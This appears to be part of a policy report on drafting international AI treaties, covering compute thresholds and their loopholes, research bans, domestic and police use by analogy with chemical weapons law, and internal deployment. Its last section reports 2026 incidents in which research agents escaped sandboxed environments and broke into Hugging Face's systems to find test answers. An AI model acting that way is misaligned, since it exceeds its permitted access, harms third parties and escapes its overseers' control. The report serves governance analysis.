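| 2023 draft treaty | 10²¹ | National regulation and safeguards |
| 2023 draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban on development, possession and use |
| MIRI draft | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft | 10²³ | Ban on post-training |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | Ban on training |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| South Korean law, Chinese framework, US draft bill | About 10²⁶ | Classification as an advanced or frontier system |

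The draft treaties would therefore ban training at a hundredth of the scale at which these governments start to give training special attention. Scher and colleagues chose the low figure out of caution and cite a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of capital ships to get below an agreed limit. But the treaty also allowed smaller warships of up to 10,000 tons, and navies promptly built heavy cruisers up to that figure. Developers would probably treat 10²⁴ FLOP as a target in the same way.

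### The limit of sixteen chips

MIRI's draft also limits hardware. A party must place any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article II* rates each H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,840 trillion (15,840 TFLOP/s) for sixteen. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 50% utilisation the group performs about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and would need:

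- about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins
- about five months to reach 10²³, the limit on post-training
- about four years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins

The chip limit caps the speed of training, and the FLOP limit caps the total compute. Together they make a banned run to train a large new model on unmonitored chips so slow that few developers would attempt it. But they do little to enforce the reporting duty, because a developer with sixteen chips can pass 10²² FLOP in two weeks without anyone noticing, a weakness that Scher and colleagues accept. The hardware limit also protects the ban on large new models much better than the ban on improving old ones, which a developer could break in only five months.

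These times also assume 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast, and at that rate Scher and colleagues calculate that it would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold. If newer chips did 4-bit operations twice as fast again, and training at such low precision worked, it would take one year to reach the ban threshold.

A treaty that limits training compute has to define what counts as an operation. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers do most of their training at lower precision, so the definition could be read to mean that a huge 16-bit run contains hardly any FLOP. MIRI's draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation then counts in full, so developers can't reduce their counted compute by switching to 8-bit.

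Developers could also try to get around the rules by splitting up their hardware. Ten groups of sixteen chips in ten towns could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks at 8-bit precision. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together. The ten groups are therefore illegal, but an inspector would have to discover that they were linked.

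### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed FLOP limit weakens faster when algorithms and data improve faster. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that once took 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴ ÷ rᵗ FLOP after t years.

| Years | FLOP needed if r = 3 | FLOP needed if r = 6 | H100s that do the work of today's 16 if r = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
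| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 0.6 |

At the slower rate, a developer trying to match today's banned model three years from now would still have to report the training run. At the faster rate, the run would fall below the monitoring threshold, and the developer could lawfully complete it in a week on sixteen chips.

Scher and colleagues use the rate of three times a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study's 95% confidence interval is wide, running from a halving of the required compute every 5 months (about 5.3 times a year) to a halving every 14 months (1.8 times a year). Progress would close the 100-fold gap between the draft's monitoring line and its ban in a little under three years at the fastest of these rates and almost eight at the slowest. Six times a year lies just outside the interval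 but is still worth planning for. The study measured how well language models predicted text, with data that ended in 2023, so it missed most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Efficiency can also improve more suddenly than an annual average suggests. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the required operations by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would reduce the hundredfold gap to about fourteenfold as soon as developers adopted it.

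The chip limit becomes outdated at the same rate, as the last column shows, but it is much harder to lower. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and would probably find one with 10,000, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A limit below one H100 would start to cover ordinary people's computers.

Laws that single out the largest models have the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold catches more models each year. The compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. Advisers on the EU AI Act have recommended raising its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP for this reason. A treaty meant to keep one dangerous capability out of reach has to lower its threshold over time, while a law meant to track the leading companies has to raise it. If a treaty said only that its parties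 would "update" the number, a government could cite the clause to support either change.

### Capability that the count misses

A developer can also make a model more capable while adding little to its official compute total. How much of this a treaty covers depends on which computation developers must count.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher", giving the student much of the teacher's ability using little compute. Training a student with one billion parameters on a trillion tokens of the teacher's output takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which nobody would have to report under MIRI's draft. A treaty could close part of this gap by counting "computation used to generate training data". The recitals of the EU AI Act, the explanatory passages at the front of the law, already count the compute used to generate synthetic data. A stricter clause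 would add the compute used to train the teacher, but this would ban every student of a very large model, including a small program that a hospital had trained to sort letters. The milder wording seems better, backed by a capability test for students of very large teachers.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training is harder to miss. The model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour whatever succeeded. MIRI's draft names both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning in its definition of a training run. The word "run" leaves a loophole, because a developer could take an existing model through ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each below the post-training limit, and add 9 × 10²³ FLOP in all. The limit should instead apply to "all training of a model and of any model from which it descends". It should also expressly include the compute spent on the model's attempts at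 tasks, which a developer could otherwise describe as ordinary use.

Ordinary use can add capability too. If an operator lets a finished model reason for longer, or runs a thousand copies on one problem, it may solve tasks it would otherwise fail. This changes no parameters, so it isn't training, and MIRI's draft explicitly excludes prompting from the methods it regulates. MIRI says that controls on use would be more invasive. In August 2025 it judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement needs to be reviewed with each new generation of models.

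A ban on using "more than X FLOP on a single task" would help little, because an operator can divide one task into many. A requirement that any capability test give the system "as much computing as its operator could supply" would be more useful. Miotti's draft takes a cruder approach, listing new prompting techniques among the reasons to lower the training threshold.

Merged models may be the easiest to overlook. A developer can combine several trained models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. Averaging arguably doesn't "optimize" anything, so it may fall outside MIRI's definition of training. Ten laboratories could each legally train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and then merge the results. The treaty could give a merged model "the sum of the training compute of its components, counting any shared run once". Without the last phrase, merging two lightly adjusted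 copies of the same model would count the original training twice.

All these clauses require someone to add up the compute used in training. Ansari points out that the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of detecting evasion through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread across several sites. A regulator can at least order a domestic company to open its records, but another state can't.

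### Who may move the threshold

The two drafts revise their thresholds differently. Under Miotti, the parties hold a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which the draft describes as "imperfect proxies". A future international agency would take over the adjustments, and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. But the draft only commits the parties to negotiate about creating this agency. Until it exists, they must rely on the conference, and the articles on reviews include no voting rule for changing a threshold. Even if the conference worked perfectly, the thresholds could be up to a year out of date, or a factor of three at the usual estimate.

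MIRI's draft allows faster changes. Its technical body proposes changes, but if delay would pose a security risk, the body's director can immediately change the FLOP limits, the chip limit or the boundaries of restricted research. An emergency change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves it.

Requiring consensus for every change favours whoever wants looser limits, because a fixed compute limit permits more capable models as algorithms improve. The draft does not address this effect of the veto. Suppose researchers find a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, and the director lowers the threshold for the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If China or the United States objects, the threshold returns to 10²⁴ a month later and now permits a model that would previously have taken 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

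Under an automatic schedule, the threshold could fall by a factor of three each year unless the Executive Council agreed to stop it, so the state that wanted looser limits would be the one needing the other's consent. Nobody has tried this with AI. The EU AI Act provides for updates to its threshold, but without a formula. If the threshold fell faster than algorithms improved, it would end up banning harmless work. The council would need an exemption for that work, and the one in MIRI's draft could serve. It allows larger runs for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. In the full draft, the technical body can grant these exemptions subject to either power's veto, while the version on the website requires a two-thirds vote of the council.

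### Restricting research

Lowering the thresholds helps only until they cover computers that can't or shouldn't be monitored. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumer computers would be morally undesirable even if it were possible, so their draft tries to slow the improvement of algorithms by restricting research.

Article VIII restricts research into training methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute required. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites or evading the thresholds, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and the design of faster or more efficient chips. A division of the technical body would label each restricted activity either "controlled", meaning researchers may continue under monitoring, or "prohibited". States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular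 applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it does not advance general capabilities.

Compute thresholds would stay useful for longer if progress slowed, which supports the case for some restriction. If the rules slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, it would take about eleven years instead of four to offset the hundredfold gap between the monitoring and ban thresholds. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden discoveries and approaches to AI that need far less computing than current methods. They argue that large gains must be possible because people learn from much less data than today's models do. A compute limit would offer little protection against a method that ran on a few ordinary machines.

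They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Many scientists would put it more strongly. A method that makes general models cheaper to train can do the same for models that read medical scans, and Article VIII would restrict it even if it were discovered at a hospital. Safety researchers would be affected too, since a technique that makes models easier to control may also make them more useful. The draft's test is whether the work would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, but researchers often can't tell where their work will lead, and an official reading a proposal would know less than they do.

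Freedom of speech is another objection, and the draft's precedents don't settle it. American law treats information on the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether that doctrine is constitutional. The United States also classed encryption as a military item and restricted its export, but stopped doing so in 1996.

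Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A government might be able to track that many people. But they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and one of them could have the next important idea. A research ban would probably stop large, well-funded programmes and miss small ones. This may be enough while progress depends on expensive experiments.

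The draft also responds to the objection that monitoring researchers would help authoritarian governments, arguing that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more. This argument is persuasive only to someone who already expects superintelligence soon, which is the main point of disagreement between critics and supporters of the research ban.

### Graded responses instead of one threshold

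Other critics object to compute thresholds in general. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, so a threshold overstates how well anyone can predict a model's abilities from its size. The draft treaties call compute a proxy and provide for revision, which partly concedes the point. But a developer just below the threshold still faces far lighter rules than one just above it, even if its model is more dangerous.

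Liu Chong, a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, argues that AI is changing too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He proposes that China and the United States instead build a system in which the level of response rises or falls with the risk. In *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, 최 relays a South China Morning Post report of 30 September 2026 on the proposal.

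Liu wants the two countries to start by agreeing on how much autonomous behaviour is dangerous, which actions by a model count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training. They would not have to share their core technology or adopt the same industrial policy, and the arrangement should survive even if their technological rivalry got worse. He also says that American companies should take the lead in disclosing risks because they keep most of their best models closed, though this part of the proposal would require little of China.

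Liu's idea partly overlaps with MIRI's draft, which already has three bands of treatment and lets its technical body pause a permitted training run if monitoring shows worrying abilities. But the draft's restrictions depend mostly on a number that the developer can calculate in advance, while Liu's would depend on an assessment of risk that can change as evidence comes in. His system could therefore respond to a small model that turned out to be dangerous and leave a large harmless one alone.

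A definition based on test results would take effect later than one based on compute, because some of the evidence appears only once a model exists. The developer would also have most of the evidence. A treaty could combine the two approaches by using compute to decide who must report and submit to tests, and the test results to decide whether the response is closer monitoring, a slowdown or a halt. The two governments would still have to agree on the level of response while a training run was under way, and whichever was ahead would have a reason to argue for a lower one.

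## Use within a state's own borders

Parties to a treaty restricting dangerous AI systems have to decide whether the restriction applies when a government uses such a system within its own borders. Police might send an armed drone into a riot, a border agency might let software decide which vehicles to stop by force, and an army might use either against rebels. Negotiators have dealt with this problem longest in chemical weapons treaties, because police forces use tear gas, a mild form of the banned weapon, almost every week.

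### Gas "in war"

The *Geneva Protocol* (1925) condemns "the use in war" of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and extends the prohibition to bacteriological warfare. Its parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". The promise applies only in war, and a state owes it only to other parties, so a government that gassed its own citizens in peacetime would not break it. Many states narrowed the promise further with reservations.

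Iraq joined the protocol in 1931. In August 1988, five days after a ceasefire ended the fighting with Iran, Iraqi aircraft began dropping chemical weapons on Kurdish villages in northern Iraq. The villagers were Iraqi citizens, and Iraq was not attacking another party to the protocol, so on a literal reading the protocol did not protect them. Other law did, because a government may not massacre villagers in war or peace. In 1995 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also concluded that customary law had come to forbid chemical weapons in internal conflicts.

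### "Never under any circumstances"

The Chemical Weapons Convention removed both limits. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Human Rights Watch points out that the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons also contain the phrase "under any circumstances", which makes them apply in peace as well as war. A party that repeated Iraq's attack today would clearly breach the convention.

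Governments wanted their police to keep tear gas, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lists "law enforcement including domestic riot control" among its permitted purposes. It separately forbids using riot control agents "as a method of warfare". It defines these agents as chemicals not listed in its schedules that quickly irritate the senses or disable people, and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends.

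Police may therefore fire tear gas at rioters, but a platoon may not use the same canister to clear a trench. Soldiers get this protection, which civilians lack, for two reasons. American troops in Vietnam had used tear gas to drive people out of bunkers and into gunfire, and a soldier who sees a cloud coming can't tell whether it is tear gas or nerve agent, so he may retaliate with something worse than tear gas.

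The Chemical Weapons Convention defines neither "law enforcement" nor "method of warfare", which leaves states room to interpret both. The United States, for example, holds that its soldiers may use tear gas on rioting prisoners of war. A more serious gap is that police may perhaps use chemicals stronger than tear gas, because the treaty permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and "including" implies that law enforcement is wider than riot control. Russia used a stronger chemical in 2002 to end the Moscow theatre siege.

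### The Moscow theatre siege

On 23 October 2002, about 40 armed Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. Three days later, Russian security forces pumped a sedative gas through the theatre's ventilation, stormed the building and killed the militants. The US State Department, quoted in LatestLY's *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing aerosol nerve agents* (2021), counts 129 dead hostages, roughly one in seven. The gas killed nearly all of them. Ambulance crews did not know what the gas was, and many unconscious survivors choked while they waited for treatment.

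Russia's health minister described the chemical as a derivative of fentanyl but did not name it. In 2012 British government chemists reported finding two fentanyl derivatives, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors. Vets use carfentanil to sedate very large animals. Such drugs act on the central nervous system, and the dose that stops a person breathing is not far above the dose that puts them to sleep. Nobody can control how much each person in a theatre inhales.

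It was hard to settle whether Russia had broken the convention. Freeing hostages is police work, and the drugs were not on the convention's schedules. But the exemption requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit the permitted purpose, and a gas that kills one hostage in seven is poorly suited to a rescue. Some lawyers argued that "law enforcement" allows only riot control agents, which would have excluded the drugs. Others saw the siege as part of the war in Chechnya, in which case the exemption might not have applied. Other governments mostly kept quiet, perhaps because they didn't want to seem to side with the hostage-takers.

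Survivors and relatives took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. In December 2011 the court held that the decision to use the gas did not violate the right to life, since the militants could have killed everyone in the building. It found that Russia had violated that right by planning the evacuation and medical care badly and by failing to investigate properly. The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, so its ruling did not clarify the chemical exemption.

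### The 2021 decision

Nineteen years after the siege, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention narrowed the exemption through the conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares that spraying these drugs as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It relies on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that the drugs are not riot control agents and can have "a very low safety margin" as aerosols. The advisers said the margin can be low because the aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the drug has to work fast.

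The conference interpreted one of the permitted purposes without amending the treaty. But under the general purpose criterion, a government that develops or stockpiles such an aerosol for its police now has no exemption, even though the decision mentions only use.

The decision is also narrow, and does not affect tear gas or drugs that police deliver by dart or needle. It includes a request for the scientific advisers to keep reviewing the subject, because the understanding rests on "the current state of scientific and technological progress". A government with a safer drug could ask to reopen the question.

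In 2020 Russia had called instead for an extensive study, agreed definitions of terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and "temporary disabling effect", and a formal amendment, according to slides by the biosecurity scholar Malcolm Dando that quote the Russian paper (Dando 2020). Definitions would have helped, but one negative vote is enough to defeat an amendment to the convention, so requiring one would have given Russia a veto.

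After Russia lost the vote by 85 to 10, its envoy Alexander Shulgin told TASS that the decision contradicted the convention and did not list the chemicals it banned. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them used in farming and medicine. But the decision restricts only one use, so a factory can still supply hospitals. A fixed list would also not have covered newly invented drugs, just as the convention's schedules did not cover Novichok.

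His other objection is stronger. The 85 supporters were fewer than half of the convention's 193 parties, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* warns that the ten opponents may not feel constrained by the decision. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' agreement on what a treaty means counts towards its interpretation, but a contested vote is weak evidence of such agreement. France's *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic to the OPCW* (2021) at least treats the Chemical Weapons Convention as the right place to handle the issue in future.

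The United States led the effort partly because it suspected Russia and Iran of pursuing these drugs for offensive purposes, according to the US government's compliance report, the *Condition 10(C) Report*. LatestLY reports that the State Department said some countries were hiding such work behind the law-enforcement exemption. The accused governments would dispute this, but an exemption that lets a state make a chemical for its police gives it an innocent explanation for the laboratory, the stock and the trained staff.

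Campaigners wanted the parties to go further and examine the equipment that delivers tear gas. The *NGO Statement on Regulation of Law Enforcement Use of Toxic Chemicals* (2021) describes a launcher that fires in salvoes, which a government used against peaceful protesters in May 2021. Such a device is also useful to an army because it can gas a whole street at once. In the statement, the campaigners ask the OPCW to determine which of these devices the convention already prohibits.

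### Civil wars but not riots

The CCW originally covered wars between states and some wars of national liberation. In December 2001 its parties amended Article 1 so that the convention and its existing protocols also apply to internal armed conflicts, meaning sustained fighting between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. The amendment binds only the parties that accept it. It excludes "internal disturbances and tensions", such as riots and isolated acts of violence.

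An army fighting rebels at home therefore may not use blinding lasers. The protocol does not prohibit police from using them on a crowd, though human rights law almost certainly does.

Lawyers separate a riot from an armed conflict by how intense the violence is and how well organised the fighters are. The government concerned makes the first judgement, and it usually has reasons to deny that a war is going on. Russia, for example, called its campaign in Chechnya a counter-terrorist operation. A treaty that applies only in armed conflict can lose its effect in such cases.

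Under the 2001 amendment, nothing in the convention affects governments' responsibility to maintain law and order by legitimate means. The amendment also lets later protocols set their own scope, so the parties could write a protocol on autonomous weapons that covers policing, if none of them objected.

### Police use of autonomous weapons

In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive charge carried by a robot. An officer steered the robot and set off the charge by remote control, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Even if the robot had found and killed the man by itself, the rules now under discussion in Geneva would not have applied.

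The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group, does not refer to policing. Its definition begins, in brackets, with the words "Within the scope of the application of the CCW", and most of its rules restate international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. A few phrases are broader. States would have to keep human control so that weapons comply with "international law, in particular IHL", and suppress violations "on territory under their jurisdiction".

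In 2024, Article 36, a British disarmament group, wanted to replace the words "in particular" with "including" so that human rights law would not seem secondary. The experts instead adopted elements in September 2026 that tie human control to international law applicable in armed conflict. Under that wording, human rights law still applies during a war, but ordinary policing is not covered.

Negotiations in the UN General Assembly could cover police weapons, because the Assembly is not limited to armed conflict. So far it has left the drafting to others, and its October 2026 resolution sends the subject back to the CCW, which has a narrower scope. The understanding Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen also covers only military decisions.

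The wording of Human Rights Watch's proposed treaty would cover police operations as well as battles. The treaty requires "meaningful human control over the use of force", and lawyers use the term "use of force" in both the law of war and human rights law.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), proposes a ban "in all circumstances" on developing and using autonomous weapons that people set off by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC warns that such weapons, once developed, could end up in law enforcement. Human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Officers therefore have to judge whether a suspect is surrendering, confused or reaching for a phone, which a sensor that reacts to body heat does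 not do.

The Red Cross also wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Police have no such targets, so if this rule applied in peacetime, it would bar them from using autonomous weapons.

If the parties put either Red Cross clause in a CCW protocol without changing the scope, it might not cover the police, because a government could argue that "all circumstances" means all circumstances of armed conflict. The ban on development would help, since police can't use a weapon nobody has developed. But a ministry could claim it was developing the weapon for the police, and so outside the protocol. To close this gap, the protocol would need a sentence applying it "in time of peace, including to law enforcement".

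Neither proposal deals with surveillance. Software that tracks protesters by their faces or ranks travellers for questioning could help a government suppress its opponents, even though it uses no force and selects nobody for attack.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI covers ordinary government use. Article 3 requires parties to apply the convention to public authorities, and to private firms working for them, wherever their AI could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes police, border agencies and courts.

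The convention does not cover matters of national defence or research on systems not yet in use. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although the party must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. According to the official commentary, the convention covers normal police work as long as national security is not at stake, so it applies to a detective who uses face recognition to find a burglar. If the same detective runs the same software on a suspected foreign agent, the government can call the search a national security matter, and the convention gives no outside body the power to overrule the government.

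Negotiators disputed these limits until the end of the talks. The original plan was for the treaty to cover both public and private actors. According to *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence* (Hickok and Shattuck, 2024), the United States, an observer, was reportedly pushing to exempt private companies as the talks closed, and security forces wanted national security systems left out. More than a hundred civil society groups asked the negotiators to drop both exemptions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told delegates that governments could use a national security exclusion as an excuse for mass surveillance at home.

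Hickok and Shattuck suggested keeping the treaty broad and letting reluctant states opt out of particular duties when they ratified. The United States would then have had weaker duties without lowering everyone else's. The negotiators did something like this for companies. Each party must address the risks from private-sector AI, but must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The negotiators wrote the national security exemption into the main text, so it covers every party, including those that didn't ask for it.

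By late October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had made such a declaration, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the principles to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The European Union will apply the principles through its AI Act. This limits their reach because, as Csernatoni (2024) notes in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, the act excludes military AI.

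The convention was not yet in force at that date. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It had one, which the European Union deposited on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", 2026) gives procedural and political reasons for the delay in ratification. Ratification can require parliamentary votes, legal checks and new domestic rules. It would also start a conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and build up shared expectations but could not punish anyone. Governments that have signed can already claim credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty, which the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls "expressive hard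 law". Signing does oblige a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies.

### The case for covering domestic use

A government's own people usually have less protection against it than a foreign army does. An enemy state can retaliate, and fear of retaliation has sometimes kept weapons out of a war. The Kurdish villagers whom Iraq attacked with chemical weapons could not retaliate. Autonomous weapons may make this worse by removing the risk that soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Human rights treaties already protect people at home, which critics cite as a reason not to cover domestic use, but those treaties mostly cover what a government does to people and do not stop it from building the systems it could use against them. China has also signed but never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

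Equipment also moves from police to armies. Clearview AI sold face recognition to American police before Ukraine used it in the war with Russia. Csernatoni lists the firm among the civilian companies that have become important in that war, and considers such repurposing more pressing than a distant catastrophe. The same war has tested the tear gas rule. In 2024 and 2025, OPCW experts confirmed that samples from the Ukrainian front contained CS, a common tear gas, though they did not assign blame. Software is easier to move than gas, because an army can copy it from an interior ministry in minutes rather than transport it to the front.

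A state can also describe military work as domestic, as the United States suspected with the aerosol drugs. An AI agent that breaks into criminals' phones under a warrant could also break into a foreign power station. The ministry that trained it could say it was meant for police work, which would be hard to disprove because police in many countries do hack suspects lawfully.

### The case against

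Supporters of a narrow treaty appeal to sovereignty, arguing that a government answers to its own citizens for how it polices them and that other states have little standing to interfere. Restrictions on domestic use also pose a practical difficulty. In a treaty on weapons of war, each state gives something up in return for protection from its rivals. But if China promised not to use some system on Chinese protesters, the United States would be no safer, so it would have little reason to spend effort or goodwill on enforcing the promise.

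That argument is strong for surveillance but weak for the most capable systems. If an AI system escapes its operators' control, the danger to neighbouring states is the same whether the operators were military or civilian. MIRI's draft agreement avoids the question for new models by restricting training regardless of who does it or why. An exemption for police would defeat that restriction, because a model that an interior ministry trained above the limit could do everything that a military one could.

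A second worry is that fewer states would join. The Chemical Weapons Convention reached 193 parties with its police exemption, and it would probably have fewer if it had banned police from using tear gas. Several military powers already oppose negotiations on autonomous weapons, including India, according to the campaign funder Lex International (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, Geo News, 2026). Covering police use would bring interior ministries into the debate as well as defence ministries.

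The Council of Europe convention suggests that exemptions don't guarantee success either. Its negotiators exempted defence and national security, but two years after opening for signature it had one ratification. This is weak evidence, because treaties often take several years to enter into force, and the United States might never have signed a broader text. Still, a drafter who offers exemptions should probably get a firmer commitment than a signature in return.

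The objection to inspection is the hardest to answer. A foreign inspector who checks how police use AI might see the names of informants, open investigations and the gaps in a border's defences. Few governments would allow this, and some would suspect the inspectors of spying. For riot control agents, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to declare only which agents they hold, not how much they hold or when police use them. An AI treaty could require governments to declare their police systems and what those systems can do, without opening any case files. Inspectors could then catch undeclared systems, but would usually miss the misuse of declared ones.

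### Three wordings

Suppose the parties have agreed on what a covered system is, and want to restrict its use. They could choose among these clauses:

- **Armed conflict only:** "No party shall use a covered system in armed conflict, whether international or internal."
- **Open exemption:** "No party shall under any circumstances use a covered system, except for law enforcement."
- **Closed list:** "No party shall under any circumstances use a covered system, except for the law-enforcement uses listed in the annex, and then only a system it has declared."

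| Situation | Armed conflict only | Open exemption | Closed list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War with another state | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Civil war | Banned, if the government admits there is one | Banned, unless the government calls it policing | Banned, unless the annex lists the use |
| Riot | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only if listed |
| Armed system at a border | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed only if listed |
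| Spying on political opponents | Allowed | Disputed | Banned, unless the annex lists it |

The armed conflict clause would be the easiest to ratify, and it matches the scope of the Geneva talks. But it would leave a government free to build a large police force of autonomous machines and transfer the machines to the army on the first day of a war. The army would then be in breach, but other states would have had no right to complain while the government was building the machines.

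The open exemption looks much stricter because it starts from a total ban, but in practice its strength would depend on the undefined term "law enforcement". The chemical convention at least requires the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the purpose, yet its parties still took nineteen years to rule out one method of delivering one kind of drug. Drafters who choose this clause should at least define law enforcement and add "and never as a method of warfare".

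Under the closed list, a government that wants a new use has to persuade the others first, whereas the open exemption leaves them to organise against a use that has already begun. An annex might permit a machine to disarm a bomb or bring down a drone over an airport, but leave out anything that selects people as targets. The list would need regular revision, and authoritarian governments would press for entries as broad as "maintaining public order", which would turn it back into an open exemption.

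The closed list seems the best choice for systems that use force or attack computer networks, since an army could borrow them. It would probably fail for surveillance, because too many governments that rely on surveillance would reject a short list, and other states would gain too little from restricting it to insist on one. A treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe could leave face recognition to human rights law, giving up some protection for people at home to gain more ratifications. The drafters would have to state this exclusion clearly in the scope clause, because a government could otherwise argue that its most dangerous systems were only surveillance.

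## Internal use before release

Product laws usually take effect when a company sells something or lets other people use it. A treaty written the same way would not restrict a dangerous AI system until its release, so the developer could run it in-house before then. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which found in early 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

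An unreleased model can do harm outside the company in several ways. It can escape from a test and act on other people's computers. Someone can steal it, and the stolen copy may be more dangerous than the public version, because researchers often work with variants that don't refuse requests. It can also help to build its successor. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that such internal use of a company's best model helps determine what it can release next, and when.

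### The 2026 incidents

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had cut off many of the training environments from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on an internal server on 12 May, and by 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test, but, as OpenAI admits in its technical report, the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

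Agents overloaded the server on 4 July and crashed it. OpenAI tightened its controls and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day. The test contained 898 problems, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, and agents stuck on those looked for answers on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. They ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

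Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. The company linked it to the break-in on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. If the laboratory had been Chinese and the victim an American power company, Washington would have had several days to mistake a failed test for an attack.

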